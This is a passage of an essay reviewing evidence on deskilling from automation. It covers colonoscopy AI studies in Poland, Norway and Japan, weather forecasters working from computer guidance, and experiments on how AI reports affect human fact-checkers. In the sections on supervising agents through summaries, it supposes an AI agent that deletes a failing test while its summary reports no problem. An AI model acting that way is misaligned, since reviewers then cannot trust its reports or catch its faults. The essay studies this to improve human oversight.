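That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Pilots whose minds wander often might also be worse at navigating for some other reason. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. On a real flight, the second pilot would also speak up. Still, the pattern closely matches the 1971 results, even though these pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, so time in the cockpit was evidently not enough to maintain their thinking skills.

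### Fewer adenomas found after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems now draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth.

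Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

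The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Allowing for the margin of error, the six-point drop could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

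Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly to blame. A doctor who relies on the system's box for part of the search may search the same way when the system is off, without the box to make up for it.

### Objections to the Polish study

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more.

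Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Since the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than that count did. But the explanation strengthens another objection, because patients from a waiting list may differ from those who came before.

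The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern. She adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

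In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they had AI, slightly better than the 22.4% they managed without it. That was still below the 28.4% from before AI arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, they should have done at least as well with AI as they used to do without it. Perhaps the system helped them little, or they had become less careful even when it was on. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the six-point drop in unaided detection has nothing to do with skill.

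Twenty randomised trials found an average gain of 8.1 points from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain could be an illusion, because doctors in the comparison groups may have got used to AI and done worse without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI at all in each trial.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The centre with the highest rate beforehand lost the most, about 12 points. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a group with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whatever happens in between. But only four of the 19 doctors improved.

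It is unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign version of this change, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths might spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or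 wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

Replying to the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the researchers who ran the Polish study describe it as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through a period without AI, a period with it, and a period after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and an adenoma is one type.)

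| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%.

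The two studies measured different things, however. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but fade once people stop using the system. This fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline that affected only the smallest ones.

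A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors used AI in some rooms and worked without it in others over the same three years. Taishi Okumura and colleagues report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53, many more than in Poland or Norway. But they all worked at one centre, they could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes.

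In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer about twice as often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the boxes draw attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. Growths that large are hard to overlook with or without a box, so the team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for. That explanation seems more likely, but only a randomised comparison could rule out Henry and East's.

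The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Together with the results from Norway and Japan, this makes a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely so far. But while doctors are used to having AI, they may search less carefully on days without it.

### Trainees who learn with the machine

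Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that an older colleague might lose. This gap could be harder to notice than a lost skill, because the trainee has no better past performance to compare with. It could also be harder to fix, because the trainee would need the whole training, while a lapsed expert may need only some practice.

The colonoscopy evidence is more encouraging than one might expect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then performed unaided. The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy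 to miss.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the system's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every box looks at the bowel wall more often and may develop a habit of thorough inspection. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer over each examination, although examination times were missing for 38% of patients.

The result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compares two ways of training doctors and has only three doctors in each group. One unusually careful doctor, or one good mentor, could account for much of the difference.

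In Norway, the inexperienced endoscopists did clearly better while they had AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026), a review that pools randomised trials, also finds a benefit. After the Norwegian doctors lost the AI, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers allowed for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Using the AI therefore seems to have left their unaided skill unchanged. However, three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

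In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees will wait for the AI's box to appear instead of learning to search, and will then miss the kinds of growth that the AI also misses. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on.

### People who see only the summary

The endoscopists in all these studies could see the bowel throughout, because the AI only added boxes to the video. If the Polish drop is real, people can search less carefully even with the raw signal in front of them. These studies didn't test what happens when people stop seeing the raw signal.

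A person who supervises AI agents only through summaries gets no practice at reading transcripts. It is hard to judge whether they would lose more skill than the endoscopists did, because the tasks are very different. Spotting a polyp is a quick visual judgement. Someone reading a transcript may have to follow an agent through 200 steps, remember what it was supposed to do and notice that it skipped a test, which is more like navigating without the computer. The closest evidence is therefore the 1971 experiment, in which people stopped flying completely and their thinking skills had faded four months later. The comparison is loose, though, because those people had only recently learned to fly.

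Some supervisors never had this skill. An engineer who has spent ten years finding faults in other people's code can use that experience when reading an agent's summary, and can open the transcript if something seems odd. A graduate whose first job is approving summaries may not know what an odd transcript looks like. We can't tell from the trainees who did well after learning with AI whether this graduate will also do well. Those trainees had performed at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision, and they looked at the image again whenever the AI drew a box on it, whereas someone reading a summary that reports no problems has no reason to open the transcript.

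Hospitals can check whether their doctors are losing skill by switching the AI off for a day and counting the adenomas the doctors find. The Polish researchers could look for a decline this way because they also had figures from before the AI was introduced. A company that moves its staff to summaries without first measuring how well they find problems in full transcripts will have no baseline for later results.

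## Weather forecasters who start from a computer's forecast

American weather forecasters have worked from computer forecasts since the late 1950s. Their employers score both the computer's forecast and the forecaster's against the actual weather, and the forecaster usually learns within a few days which was closer. Few other people have supervised machine output for so long with such regular feedback. The scores also give weather services a baseline that companies usually lack when they move their staff to summaries.

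### From observations to a forecast

A forecaster's raw signal consists of satellite images, radar, weather-station measurements and balloon readings. Software discards readings that look wrong and combines the rest with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A numerical model starts from that estimate and calculates what happens next. The American Global Forecast System does this with equations for how wind, moisture and heat move (Michigan Public, 2025).

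Weather models repeat some errors. For instance, a model that smooths out a valley may always forecast temperatures there that are too warm on clear nights. Statistical guidance corrects such errors. The best-known kind, model output statistics (MOS), uses equations that relate a model's past output to the weather that local stations then recorded. The forecaster looks at the guidance, the models it is based on and the observations, and decides what to change.

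Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, describe a simpler correction that this American national centre used for temperature. The software keeps a running estimate of the model's error at each place, updates it with

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error,

and subtracts the result from the next forecast. If a model suddenly starts running 10°F too warm, the correction removes 0.2°F after one day and needs about five weeks to remove half the error. It works well on errors that persist, but it can do almost nothing about an error that appears today because a cold front is moving faster than the model predicted. A person who looks at the observations might catch that one.

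### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the US National Weather Service's Western Region, wrote in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Many forecasters did this, and he called it "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

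Snellman acknowledged that "wise old forecasters" had been wrong to predict that numerical models would never produce a decent forecast. He put much of the blame on incentives. Managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised them when they were right.

His evidence of decline was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had got slightly worse over six years and then improved for two, which he admitted could have other explanations. (He noted that Chicago's forecasts had also improved markedly after 1951, the year he left the office.)

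He had better evidence that forecasters could break the habit. In December 1975 his region began scoring each office's rain probabilities against the guidance and sending every office a weekly ranking. That winter the region issued its best rain probabilities so far, and its forecasters beat the guidance by their widest margin yet in the later parts of the forecast, which extended about 40 hours ahead. This evidence covers only one winter and has no comparison group. But the forecasters had not suddenly learned more meteorology, so some of the earlier shortfall was probably due to a lack of effort.

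Airport forecasts showed a larger gap. Over seven months in 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while the guidance predicted 11%. For poor visibility, forecasters predicted about a third and the guidance 13%. Predicting bad conditions more often would also raise the hit rate, and the official scoring system rated the two sets of forecasts about equal. However, pilots care most about these bad conditions.

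Snellman asked how a forecaster who accepted the guidance on ordinary days could perform well in a crisis, and compared such a forecaster to an athlete who plays only the big games and never practises.

### The problem of the day

Beth Crandall and Gary Klein, who studied nurses and firefighters, also studied forecasters with Rebecca Pliske. In *Competence in Weather Forecasting*, they found that skilled forecasters begin by looking for the problem of the day, the feature of the weather most likely to make the forecast go wrong, such as fog that may not clear before the morning flights or rain that may turn to snow. They form their own picture of the atmosphere and use it to judge the computer models. Less skilled forecasters go through the available forecast products and settle for a best estimate. Muller, in *Week 2*, part of a course for people who train forecasters, assigns the chapter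 for its account of competent forecasters' mental models.

The two approaches may produce the same number on a quiet day. But a forecaster who thinks the fog will clear once the wind picks up at nine can check then whether this is happening, while one who has only a best estimate has no particular expectation about the next few hours to check.

Forecast offices have routines that help forecasters notice when something is wrong. Daipha's *Masters of Uncertainty*, a study of one office, describes the briefing at each change of shift. The departing forecaster goes through the displays that mattered and argues for the decisions they made, while the incoming forecaster tries to work out what the day's problem will be. Like the new arrivals at Three Mile Island, the incoming forecaster has not spent hours defending an explanation, although they may pick one up from the briefing.

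*Minding the Weather* (Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, 2023), a book about expert forecasters, draws on studies of this kind. In a review of the same title, McCarthy reports that experts have a large mental library of past cases, including their failures, and think about the weather more abstractly than merely proficient colleagues do. Forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb stop developing. According to the publisher's summary, forecasting depends on both people and technology, and human expertise "will always be necessary".

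Interviews can help describe how experts think, but they can't establish that experts always forecast better than the computer. An expert may have a detailed mental picture of the atmosphere and still predict tomorrow's temperature no more accurately than the computer does.

### Forecasting without the models

Canadian forecasters tested what happens when they have to build their own picture of the weather. *Experiment in forecasting without numerical models*, by Baerg, Neil and Lauze, describes a precedent, an experimental office designed to run for two weeks alongside the Pacific Weather Centre. Meteorologists there worried that the growing amount of model output was harming forecasters' work.

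*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes a later version in Winnipeg. For two weeks in early 2001, three forecasters started from the text of an automated forecast from a system called SCRIBE. They could then use radar, satellite images, balloon soundings and surface observations, but no other model output. They improved on SCRIBE by more than anyone had expected. They also did significantly better than the official forecasters, who could use the models as well.

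The official forecasters could have ignored the models and used the same observations as the Phoenix team, so having the models seems to have made their forecasts worse, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent on the radar. The Phoenix team may instead have done better because they were more enthusiastic, since they knew they were testing whether forecasters still mattered. A fairer test would have compared them with an equally keen team that kept the models. But the office repeated the exercise with more than a dozen other groups, including one of senior staff and one of recent graduates, and every group beat SCRIBE by a wide margin and the official forecasts by at least a little.

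These groups needed only a week or two without the models to do better. Such quick improvement looks more like a change of habit than the recovery of a lost skill. Critics suggested something similar about the Polish endoscopists.

The same office got a very different result for forecasts further ahead. It had automated those forecasts in 2001, and its meteorologists complained that they could do better. Purcell and Carlsen recount that the office offered to score any changes the meteorologists proposed, but nobody accepted for more than three years. Then Carlsen, who had the best scores in the office that year, agreed to revise forecasts for five cities over about ten weeks in the autumn of 2004, a season when SCRIBE performed especially badly.

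Carlsen compared half a dozen models every day and cut SCRIBE's error by 4%. A deliberately crude routine that his colleagues had written cut it by 9%. The routine made every sunny forecast a bit cloudier and raised the daytime high whenever it was too close to the overnight low.

Most of Carlsen's gains came from correcting SCRIBE's regular biases, which a few lines of code could do as well. He used the most meteorology when changing rain forecasts, but only 27 of those 75 changes were improvements. The models could be wrong even when they agreed, and some forecasts he left unchanged had significant errors.

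The two experiments are consistent if the advantage comes from the observations. A radar image shows a forecaster where the rain is now, which helps a great deal in forecasting this afternoon's weather, but it contains little information about Saturday's weather that the models haven't already extracted.

### How much people add

The fullest comparison comes from the Weather Prediction Center. For heavy rain, Novak and colleagues use the threat score,

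threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The score leaves out correct forecasts of no heavy rain, which would otherwise dominate the result because heavy rain is rare. For next-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain, the American Global Forecast System's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, when it had three misses or false alarms for every hit.

| Forecast | The machine's forecast | How the forecasters did |
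|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, next day | Two American models | 20–40% better |
| An inch of rain, next day | The European model | 5–15% better |
| An inch of rain, next day | A corrected combination of many models | About the same |
| Highest temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | MOS | 4–5% better |
| Highest temperature, 5 to 7 days ahead | The corrected average of many runs of the European model | Worse |

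The forecasters' lead over the individual American models stayed roughly constant for two decades. In both 2001 and 2012, the Global Forecast System would have needed another 13 or 14 years, at its usual rate of progress, to match that year's forecasters. The forecasters were using those models, and their forecasts improved as the models did.

The forecasters did not beat the combined and corrected computer forecasts, which were harder to beat. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that even a simple average of MOS forecasts had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, the Weather Prediction Center's staff normally received the European runs about nine hours before they issued their final forecast. On average, their forecasts would have been more accurate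 if they had passed on the corrected average unchanged, which Snellman told forecasters not to do.

Forecasters improved MOS temperatures most when they changed them a lot. Changes of 8°F or more reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. Forecasters seem to have some ability to tell when MOS is badly wrong, but Novak and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for the best guidance. When predicting three inches of rain in a day, forecasters clearly beat the individual models one day ahead but did no better than the combined forecast. Three days ahead, they had no clear advantage over any of the competitive models.

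These results cover two kinds of weather, and the comparison with the best guidance covers only 2011 and 2012. Computer forecasts have improved since then, so the forecasters' margin over them on routine forecasts is unlikely to have grown.

### Why an average can mislead

Average accuracy can be a poor measure of what people add to a forecast, as Brooks explains in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an undated essay that uses figures from 1993. That year, MOS forecasts of the next day's temperature were within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F over 98% of the time, so a forecaster had the chance to make a big difference on about 14 of the year's 730 highs and lows.

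He imagines two forecasters with partly perfect knowledge. One moves every imperfect MOS forecast 1°F in the right direction. The other changes a MOS forecast only when it would be wrong by more than 10°F, and then gets the temperature exactly right. By a standard measure of error, the first improves on MOS by 17.4% and the second by 11.1%. But the second would have prevented every bad surprise of the year, and nobody would notice the first forecaster's work.

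So a weather service that judged its staff by average error could conclude that they add little, even if they add a lot on the days that matter. It could also reward them for making small changes to forecasts that were already good enough. Brooks's example doesn't show that real forecasters resemble the second forecaster. A service would have to score the difficult days separately to find out.

### Hurricanes and AI models

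Hurricane forecasting is useful to study because most of its cases matter and the US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast scores every year. AI weather models have also made an obvious difference there. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations of physics.

The center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model was more accurate than the official forecasts at two to five days ahead. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model and set accuracy records in the Pacific.

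Forecasters could consult DeepMind's output, so their forecasts were not independent of it. They would have predicted paths a little better by copying it, but they could only know that afterwards. It was the model's first season, and they had little reason to trust it over combinations of older models that had done well for years.

They also had to learn what each model was good for. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model beat the official forecast of storms' paths in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength. A forecaster who trusted its predictions of strength because its predictions of paths were good would have made a serious mistake.

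Predicting strength is harder, especially during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. About a tenth of the center's Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved it. Among storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly, the official forecasts detected more episodes than the models available at the time. The official forecasts also had higher threat scores, which penalize false alarms, so forecasters were not simply predicting rapid intensification more often. But in the eastern Pacific, some models did better than the official forecasts at predictions more than a day and a half ahead.

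This is the best recent evidence that people add something in rare, dangerous cases, but most of it dates from before the center used AI models. Across all Atlantic storms in 2025, the official forecasts and DeepMind's predicted strength about equally well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports the same for 2026, using figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and much of the Pacific. A consensus that weights several models by their past performance was more accurate than both.

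Forecasters and models can be very accurate together, as they were for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5 in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the center's forecast of the storm's position was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, its parent agency. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better.

The official forecasts have another advantage that error scores don't measure. From 2023 to 2025, they changed less from one issue to the next than the leading models' forecasts did. A county deciding whether to evacuate can't plan around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours.

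### Automate the ordinary days?

This record could be read as a case for taking people off routine forecasts. If forecasters can't improve on the best guidance on an ordinary day, their time is better spent on storms or on helping a city decide when to close its schools. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, expect that as models improve, forecasters will make adjustments mostly for high-impact events. At a forum in 2004, some meteorologists had already proposed that forecasters become "forecast managers", who would step in only at critical moments, as airline pilots do (summarised in Stuart, Market and colleagues, *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*).

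The comparison with pilots also supports the opposite reading. The Boeing pilots in the simulator could still fly by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. Forecasters need much the same ability to follow a situation when the models fail. Brooks adds that models tend to fail in the most difficult weather, when forecasters most need their help. If forecasters are valuable mainly in rare emergencies, a service that lets them stop analysing the weather the rest of the time may lose that value too.

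Nobody seems to have measured how quickly forecasters lose this ability. Project Phoenix suggests that those who still have it can start using it again within weeks. But its forecasters had all worked in offices where people routinely wrote forecasts, so it can't show how well someone would forecast after ten years of approving automatic forecasts.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because forecasters can practice without changing the public forecast. Carlsen made his revisions after the automated forecast had gone out, and the office still scored them. Forecasters could write their own forecast before opening the guidance, then compare the two and learn from the result. The public would get whichever version has the better record. This takes staff time, and a service that automates to save money may not want to pay for it.

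### Why forecasters can keep learning

Forecasting meets the two conditions for trustworthy intuition unusually well. Forecasters can check today's temperature forecast against a thermometer by tomorrow evening. The reading doesn't depend on their opinion, and a forecast of rain doesn't cause rain, whereas the physician who predicted typhoid was spreading it. Each forecaster gets hundreds of these checks a year, including for days when nothing happened. Feedback is much scarcer for the events that matter most. The whole Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, and a local forecaster may wait years for a second ice storm.

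Forecasters can also still see the observations. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues recommend laying a satellite image over a model's starting picture of the atmosphere to find where that picture is wrong. Such checks matter more as model output becomes more realistic. Some models now produce simulated radar images that look very like real ones, and Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues warn that these can lull forecasters into accepting them as fact. But forecasters have the real radar on another screen, and within an hour it will show whether the storm is where the model put it.

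Someone who approves an AI agent's work from a summary often has neither advantage. If the agent deleted a test that kept failing, the fault may never surface, or may surface months later, after everyone has forgotten the approval. The reviewer would then count a bad decision as a good one and learn to trust the next summary a little more.

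## Experiments on what to give a reviewer: a verdict, a critique, the evidence or a summary

People who review an AI agent's work rarely get the quick corrections that forecasters get, so more depends on what they see at the time. An AI could give them its conclusion, a critique of their own work, the evidence it found, or a summary of a long record. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly in separate experiments with different people and tasks, so the results can only be compared roughly.

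### A route that came before the thinking

Klein and colleagues mentioned two earlier experiments when they predicted that a computer's assessment would make people slower to notice problems. In one, from 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy asked aviation professionals to replan flights already in the air, for instance to avoid storms. With the simplest version of the planning software, they sketched a new route and the computer worked out consequences such as fuel use. The most automated version proposed a route itself.

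The software didn't allow for storms that might grow or move differently from the forecast, so it could propose an efficient route that ran too close to bad weather. People who saw the computer's proposal early on were more likely to accept a poor route of this kind than people who had to sketch their own.

Both groups could see the same storms on the same map, so the proposal didn't hide anything. The likelier cause is the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris suspected in their navigation task. Drawing a route prompts people to think about where a storm will be in an hour, but they can approve a finished route without thinking about that.

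The experiment needed a case where the computer was wrong, so it can't show how often this would matter in an airline's daily work. The proposed route would presumably be good on most days, and it might be one a busy planner would not have found.

### Criticism after the work

In the other experiment, from 1999, Guerlain and colleagues reversed the order. They studied blood-bank technologists, who must identify a patient's antibodies before a transfusion. A technologist tests the patient's blood against a panel of cells and rules out the antibodies that don't fit the results. Technologists can easily rule one out on too little evidence, and a missed antibody can cause a dangerous transfusion reaction.

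The technologists did this work on a screen, and the software commented when a step looked mistaken or when someone was about to finish without a standard check. Technologists who received this criticism made significantly fewer wrong identifications than those who worked without it.

A critique of this kind has two advantages over a verdict. The technologist has already formed a view of the case and can compare the comment with it. The comment also concerns one step, which the technologist can check in a moment, whereas checking a verdict requires redoing the whole case.

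However, this method requires a person to do the whole job first. That is reasonable for testing one patient's blood, but it defeats the purpose of handing a 212-step task to an agent. The method also suits work with a standard procedure, where software can recognise a bad step. And if the software flags nothing, the technologist may take that as approval, as readers of mammograms seem to have done when the computer left a cancer unmarked.

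Newer critics comment on an AI system's work instead of a person's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) discusses one example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which points out flaws in AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone, so they weren't adding much of a check.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of helping people decide whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

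The fact-checker always produced these parts in the same structure, so the researchers could hide some of them. One group saw only the search results, another also saw the quotations, and others saw various combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence score. A further group saw a short debate consisting of two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, and a tenth group worked without help. Each group had about 72 people, recruited online and not selected for skill at fact-checking.

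The main comparison covers the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. The AI judged 60% of these correctly, unaided people 69%, and people given search results and quotations 73.3%. No other form of help clearly improved on working alone.

Help may raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, and an overall score can hide these opposite effects, as Bridgers (2024) explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, before the results were in. People rely on the AI too much if they do worse with its help than they would have done alone when it is wrong. They rely on it too little if they still make mistakes when it has the right answer. The researchers therefore separated the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct.

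| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
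| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% correct | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Of the forms tested, the full report helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. People over-relied on it even though the researchers had warned them in several places that it could mislead. A verdict without support did less harm, perhaps because it gave people no argument to persuade them. But some of the entries marked "no clear change" narrowly missed statistical significance, so the results don't establish that a bare verdict is safe.

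Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues note that they counted a case as wrong if the final verdict was wrong, even if the evidence behind it was sound. The AI might have found the right page and misread it, and a person who saw only the page could still reach the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would do if the search had missed the decisive page. The quotations did come from the web pages, but the AI chose them, and an accurate quotation can give a false impression of the rest of the page.

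The debate kept people from over-relying on the AI but didn't help them. It was twice as long as any other form of help, and people may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as a method.

### How often the machine has to be right

A report that helps in some cases and harms in others can still be worth showing. Suppose the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, and its report adds g points to people's accuracy when it is right and costs l points when it is wrong. The report raises average accuracy if

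p × g > (1 − p) × l.

For the report with quotations, reasoning and verdict, g was about 15 points. If l were 20, showing the report would raise people's accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 57% of the time. The AI was right about 60% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences, so the gain and the loss would almost cancel. If it were right 90% of the time, the same report would raise accuracy by more than 11 points.

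So a company that tested the two designs on ordinary cases might well choose the full report over the quotations, then find that the report didn't help with difficult cases. The average result also wouldn't show that people had become worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which is usually the reason for having them review its work.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

The researchers had picked out the 280 sentences as part of a second idea, dividing the work between people and the AI. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common verdict. If that share was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise, people decided by majority vote.

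Across all 1,918 sentences the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and unaided people voting together were right 80.6% of the time. Dividing the work gave 89.3%. The AI decided 85.4% of the sentences and, working back from the published figures, must have got about 92.4% of those right, while people got 71.3% of the rest:

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%.

When people voted using search results and quotations, they got 84.5% of the difficult sentences right, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is higher than either people or the AI managed alone, and such results are uncommon. A review that Jain and colleagues cite found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone.

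By the same figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 of them were in the doubtful sentences that people reviewed. The other 125 or so were in sentences the AI was confident about, which nobody reviewed. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist still looked at every low-risk mammogram.

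The method also needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy, as this one did. The AI was more accurate when its answers agreed more often. But the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

### When the reviewers improved

By the third round of experiments, the same pool of people had become better at the task. Unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer gave people a significant advantage, and people did worse with the full report, which included a verdict and confidence score, than they did alone.

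Some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% could also be due to practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round, while people from the earlier rounds could take part in the experiment that produced the 91.3%. In the third round, dividing the work gave 90.3%.

Jain and colleagues call the best combination of people and AI "a moving target". Help that a beginner needs can distract someone more skilled. The forecasters in Winnipeg, for example, did better when they put the computer models away. A company that tested its review screen on new staff would have to test it again a few months later, as they gained skill. It would also need sentences, or agent runs, with known right answers, and these get harder to find as AI systems take on work that few people can check.

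### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Much expert work involves choices with more than one defensible answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests that experts who hand their work to an agent often don't make these choices themselves. People usually assume that they do, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

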